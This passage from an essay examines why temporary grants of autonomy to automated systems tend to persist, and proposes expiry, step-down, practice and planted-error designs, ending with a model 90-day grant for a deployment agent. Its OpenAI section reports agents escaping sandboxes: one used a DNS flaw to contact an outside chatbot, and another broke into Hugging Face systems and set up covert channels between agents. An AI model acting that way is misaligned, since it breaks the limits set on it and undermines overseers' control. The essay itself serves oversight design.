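| YouTube in 2020 | Removing videos without review | "Temporary", no date | Partly reversed from September 2020 | YouTube | People who posted videos | Yes |
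| Pensions | Deciding whether and how much to save | None | Persisted, but its effect faded | The saver | The saver | Yes |
| Organ donation | Presuming consent from silence | None | Changed registers far more than donations | Families, legislatures | Families, patients awaiting organs | Yes |
| Autopilots | Routine flying | None | Persisted | Pilots, within airline and airspace rules | Passengers, crews | Partly |
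| MCAS | Moving the stabiliser in some conditions | None | Grew, then shrank after two crashes | Boeing, the FAA | Passengers, crews | Not reliably |
| Insulin pumps | Adjusting the background dose | None | A third left the first pump's automatic mode | The user | The user | Yes, at least at first |
| Colonoscopy AI | Part of the search for growths | Trials | Norwegian clinics removed it | Hospitals | Patients | Disputed |
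| Utah prescribing | Issuing some prescriptions | 12 months, two extensions at most | Running, on tighter terms | The state, the company | Patients | Yes, but harder to restore later |

Automatic approval and routine use of the autopilot persisted. The French cameras did too, although Parliament had to vote to renew them each time, so neglect can't explain their survival. YouTube, the FAA and many early pump users took back only some authority. YouTube continued to rely on software more than before, and MCAS is still in use in a weaker form.

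The effect of pension defaults faded in a different sense. Most people enrolled by default stayed enrolled while they kept their jobs, but colleagues without the default caught up, and many of those who left took the money out. Opt-out laws for organ donation changed who was officially recorded as a donor but had little effect on whether organs were donated, because a nurse still asks the family for consent.

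These cases are not a random sample. They are cases with good records, which often exist because something went wrong or a government ordered an evaluation. An AI agent's permission that expired on schedule leaves little to study, and so does one that has continued unnoticed for years. Missing the first kind makes temporary grants seem to become permanent too often, while missing the second has the opposite effect. The cases therefore can't show what share of all temporary grants become permanent, but they can still count against an explanation that predicts the wrong outcome.

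### Why some delegations came back

Visible errors seem to explain only some of the cases in which people take autonomy back. YouTube brought reviewers back after successful appeals surged. But Parliament extended the French trial even though senators reported that every fall alert had been false, and MCAS kept its full authority for more than four months after the first crash. Conversely, Utah tightened its terms before any accident, and many pump users left automatic mode even though average glucose control had improved. Errors seem to matter most when they burden whoever can act on them, and the false alarms in Cannes burdened operators rather than Parliament.

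Effort is a better explanation where individuals choose the mode themselves. Users of Claude Code and of Medtronic's first pump gradually moved away from whichever mode interrupted them. This is compatible with the finding by Jachimowicz and colleagues that ease made no measurable difference to default effects, because they rated how easy it was to switch. A person switches once, whereas a reviewer who stays in manual mode has to make an effort at every command. Effort explains little about the French cameras or MCAS, though, because no individual chose between modes in those cases.

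Most of these delegations persisted without any decline in people's ability to take the work back, though such a decline is the most worrying explanation for persistence. French operators could watch their screens as before, and a saver needs no skill to stop contributing. Lost skill matters more when someone tries to reverse a grant. YouTube could call back reviewers who still knew the rules, but in a few years Meta may have none to call. Lost skill is therefore a poor explanation for a grant's first renewal, though it becomes plausible after many renewals.

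The interests of whoever sets the default explain who pushes for more delegation, but not whether the delegation lasts. Anthropic gains when people use its agent more, the French police wanted to keep the cameras, and Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. Medtronic also wanted people to use its automatic mode, but a third of them stopped. Those users, like savers, experienced the results themselves and could reverse the delegation. In most of the other cases, the errors affected passengers, patients or customers who could not change the setting, so reversal depended on a regulator or on a company that had its own reasons to act.

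The ten rows can be compared in so many ways that some pattern would probably appear by chance. This one is worth testing on a case that wasn't used to find it.

### OpenAI takes its models off the live internet

In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew its most capable models' access to the live internet during training. Campbell (2026) reported the decision on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

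The immediate trigger was an incident on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task found a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job kept running until two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's safety measures.

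A breach in July, before the events of September, was also a cause. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It turned an internal software store into a message board for agents that were supposed to be separate, and reached the internet through the same store. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI rebuilt its research systems for offline training after that breach.

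Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, and he doubted that the safety benefit would justify a company doing it alone (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the*, 2026). OpenAI took a less demanding approach, cutting off the models but keeping some outside connections for monitoring and testing. Anthropic had restricted live access for its newest models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

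The case fits the pattern reasonably well. OpenAI could reverse the delegation and had a workable substitute in the stored web. The errors also harmed OpenAI itself, through a breach of its own systems and a stopped training programme. Its commercial interest presumably favoured keeping the delegation, so a prediction based on that interest alone would have been wrong. But Hugging Face also bore some of the harm in July, and outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI acted to protect itself and how much because of the publicity.

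The reversal is also narrower than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, separates research from internal and external deployment. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, though monitoring continues.

The restriction has no end date either. It lasts until OpenAI has developed stronger security, and there is no public test for when that has happened. A board committee oversees these safety decisions, but OpenAI will judge whether its own security is strong enough, and it gains from restoring access.

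### An end date and someone to enforce it

Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes five conditions for an acceptable grant of autonomy. People must authorise the delegation and be able to revoke it, its scope must be limited, and people must be able to work out what the system did and why. They must also be able to contest its actions and must keep the practical abilities that supervision requires. Authority that comes from a default setting, without meaningful control by the user, fails the authorisation condition.

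These conditions are sensible, but a grant could meet all five and never end. As the two-state model showed, having the power to revoke a grant doesn't ensure an occasion to use it. The designs below mostly try to create such occasions and to make ending the grant a practical option. The evidence for them comes from other fields or from single cases, so it is more useful for identifying weak designs than for judging how well good ones work.

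An expiry clause needs a fallback that works on the day the grant ends. The French trial lapsed for at least ten months without much disruption because operators still had their ordinary cameras. A lapse may be harder for Utah once physicians review only a sample. Keeping a fallback ready costs money, which looks wasted while the system performs well. If an expiry clause fails, it will probably be because managers cut this spending and then renewed the grant because nothing could replace the system. An institution can test the fallback by running it for a day, early enough to repair it before the renewal decision.

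Who renews a grant matters at least as much as when it comes up for renewal. American presidents renewed their own emergency powers over Iran for more than four decades, whereas the PATRIOT Act's bulk collection of phone records ended when Congress had to vote. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend a similar separation for AI, in which the person overseeing an agent does not benefit from approving its output. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* goes further and proposes that an outside body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves.

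Outside review takes time, and the reviewer usually knows less about the work. A reviewer who gets no credit for the hours saved but takes the blame for an accident may also refuse too often. For a measure meant to be temporary, this seems better than approving too often. A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may depend on the beneficiary for evidence, as Utah did when Doctronic's own physicians checked its first cases.

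Criteria written in advance help with this, because the beneficiary can't choose the standard after seeing the results. Legion Health's agreement sets such criteria, whereas the French senators named no result that would end the camera trial. But criteria set in advance can be too easy to meet or measure the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues warn about approval rates. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries, and a high approval rate would then partly reflect poor review.

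Each extension should also trigger a review that compares everything the system can now do with what it could do before the original grant. Boeing compared each version of MCAS only with the one before, so nobody assessed the changes as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends partly on its tools, from its autonomy, which depends on how far it acts without the user. If a company gives an agent access to a customer database without changing its approval settings, a review of autonomy alone would show no change, even though the agent could now do far more damage.

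Such reviews can be slow, as the FAA's was for the redesigned MAX, though most grants need much less review. They are most likely to fail by listing permissions without working out what they allow. For example, a review might list the rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program without considering what those programs could do. A system can also change while its permissions stay the same, if the developer replaces the model.

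### Rules that act between renewals

A step-down rule reduces autonomy when a condition is met, even if the grant hasn't expired, and it works best when it takes effect automatically. In September, OpenAI staff were looking at the problem within about 20 minutes, but the agent's job ran for two more hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers haven't written a stop into their own programs, and output also stops if the control fails. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically.

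Offline training makes this rule easier to write because any internet connection can trigger the stop. If some internet use were normal, a monitor would have to judge which connections were suspicious.

Most tasks have no such clear signal, so rules produce false alarms. These waste time and can also lead people to give up on a system; alarms were among the reasons people abandoned Medtronic's first pump. A rule can also track the wrong thing, like the one in Claude Code that counts only blocked commands. A rule that reduces autonomy also needs a rule for restoring it. If one approval restores automatic mode, as it does in Claude Code, the reduction may last only seconds.

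### Practice and planted errors

Manual practice keeps people able to take over from an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed.

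The evidence that people lose skills when a system does the work is mixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues its case and lists proposals but reports no new experiments. Pilots lost track of navigation they no longer practised, but experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline after a period with AI. Nobody knows how much practice people need to review software or prescriptions well. The drawback of requiring practice is clearer, because manual work is slower and sometimes worse than the system's. A practice quota, like a required number of hand-flying hours, fails if people fill it with the easiest cases.

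Planted test cases measure whether reviewers are still reading. Someone inserts a known error into the agent's output, makes sure it can do no harm, and records whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same method and revealed a failure that users' approval rate could not.

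Planting errors resolves the ambiguity in the override rate that Boudreaux suggested tracking, because each planted error is known to be wrong. Even ten tests are informative. If reviewers must catch at least eight of the ten errors, a reviewer who normally catches 90% would pass 93% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 5% of the time. The catch rate also improves estimates of the system's own error rate. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find no real ones in n cases, the upper limit on the system's error rate rises from 3/n to about 3.75/n.

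The tests can fail if reviewers learn to recognise them, or if the planted errors are much cruder than real ones. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may try to score well on the measure at the expense of what it is meant to track.

### Choosing without a default

New staff at the American financial company joined its pension plan much sooner when they had to make an active choice than when they had to enrol by telephone. For an AI agent, a form might ask a team to choose manual or automatic approval for the current project, with neither option preselected. Adding this question would take little effort.

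But people who don't know what the options mean may copy the last project's answer, and the form works only once unless somebody schedules the question again. The wording can also favour one answer, as in Claude Code's offer to switch to auto mode.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a related technique, in which reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation can't anchor them. The same idea would improve renewals. The decision-maker would write down how much autonomy they would grant the agent if it were new, and only then see the current settings.

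### When renewal becomes a habit

Most of these designs require people to decide again, and repeated decisions can become automatic, as they seemed to for Anthropic's testers late in a session. An institution that replaces a permanent permission with one that must be signed every week may not give the decision any more thought.

The reply is sound, and it counts against very short terms. If a 90-day grant has an even chance of renewal at each review, cutting the term to 30 days makes the grant last longer on average if reviewing more often raises that chance above about 83%.

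But rare decisions become formalities too. The House of Commons kept the emergency Covid powers at every six-monthly vote, and longer gaps would not have helped members who could only accept or reject the whole package. A renewal is more likely to be a real decision if people have already tried the fallback that follows a refusal, and if approval requires new evidence. A limit on the number of renewals helps even when nobody pays attention. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about rotation, planted tests and audits, which still work when a reviewer's judgement has weakened.

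A more radical reply is that better AI will make this human attention unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that the required reliability remains undemonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people could make oversight worse. The reply is more plausible for routine commands, since Anthropic's classifier did far better than its human testers. Organisations could sensibly let software check most individual actions and have people concentrate on the terms of the grant, because a classifier that judges one command at a time doesn't check whether the staff shortage that justified the arrangement is over.

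### Ninety days without approval

A hypothetical firm releases about 120 software changes a week. An agent prepares them, and eight engineers share the approvals. Each approval takes 20 minutes, for a total of 40 hours a week, or five hours per engineer. When four engineers leave, the firm lets the agent deploy changes without approval for 90 days while it recruits.

If the firm renews a 90-day grant 95% of the time, the grant's expected life is T/(1 − r) = 90/0.05 = 1,800 days, or almost five years. At a 50% renewal rate, it is 180 days. A firm that writes only "for 90 days, subject to review" leaves the renewal rate to habit. It could instead write the grant like this:

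1. Reason. Four of eight release engineers have left. The grant covers the shortage and ends early if the firm again has six.
2. Scope. The agent may deploy changes to the public website and help pages once they pass the automatic tests. It may not change payments, customer accounts, databases, access rights or its own permissions. An engineer approves everything outside this scope.
3. Total limit. The agent may deploy at most 30 changes a day. If changes that nobody has reviewed come to affect a tenth of the website's code, the agent stops until an engineer has read them.
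4. Term. The grant runs from 10 a.m. on Tuesday 5 January 2027 to 10 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027. The permission then switches itself off unless the firm has renewed it.
5. Fallback. An engineer approves every deployment. Until the firm has six engineers, it deploys at most 60 changes a week. The firm tests this arrangement for the whole of Wednesday 17 March.
6. Practice. Each engineer reviews three randomly chosen changes a week before the agent deploys them. Once a month, each engineer also deploys a change and undoes it without the agent.
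7. Planted tests. By 22 March, an engineer from another team adds ten faulty changes to these reviews and makes sure none can reach the website. Managers may not use the results to assess individual staff.
8. Step-down. Approval returns automatically if the agent takes the website down or exposes customer data, if engineers undo three of its changes in one calendar week, or if monitoring fails. Any release engineer may also restore approval without giving a reason. Only the head of customer support may lift it again.
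9. New abilities. If the agent gets a new model, tool or permission, approval returns until the head of customer support has compared everything it can now do with what it could do on 4 January.
10. Renewal. The head of customer support decides by 22 March, after first writing down what autonomy a new agent should have. Renewal requires that the firm still has fewer than six engineers and advertised the vacant posts by 1 February. Engineers must have undone no larger a share of the agent's changes than of similar changes that people approved in late 2026. They must have caught eight of the ten planted faults, and the test on 17 March must have worked. An engineer from another team checks the figures. If any condition fails, or nobody decides, the grant ends.
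11. Limit. The firm may renew once, for 90 days, on the same terms. Anything longer is a permanent change, which needs its own proposal and safety review.

The limit on renewals is much of what keeps the grant temporary. With at most one renewal, the grant lasts 176 days on average if the chance of renewal is 95% and 135 days if it is 50%, so the firm no longer has to guess how firm a busy manager will be.

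The remaining engineers also have time for the fallback. Sixty approvals a week take 20 hours, or five hours per engineer, the same as before the shortage, but half the changes have to wait. During the grant, the random reviews take four hours a week, so the agent still saves most of the time engineers would spend on approvals.

The step-down rule is a compromise between false alarms and delay. If engineers normally undo 0.5% of the agent's changes, the three reversals in one week that trigger the rule will happen by chance in about a quarter of 90-day terms. If the rate rises to 2%, the rule will take a little over two weeks on average to trigger. Requiring four reversals would make false alarms rare but roughly double the delay.

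There is still little evidence for renewing the grant. By 22 March, engineers will have reviewed about 130 randomly chosen changes. If they catch 80% of faults and find none, the true fault rate could still be almost 3%, or about three faulty changes a week among those nobody reviews. That may be tolerable on a help page, where someone can undo a mistake in minutes, so the scope of the grant matters more than a clean record.

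The head of customer support hears from customers when a change goes wrong and gains little from faster releases, but may still give in to the head of engineering. The firm can also make the arrangement permanent in July, as France did with its emergency powers. The terms can't prevent that, but they require the firm to argue openly for a permanent system.

The condition about vacant posts addresses a problem that an expiry date alone would not. Once the agent covers for the missing engineers, the firm has less reason to replace them. The shortage could then last as long as the grant does, and the firm could truthfully give it as the reason for every renewal.
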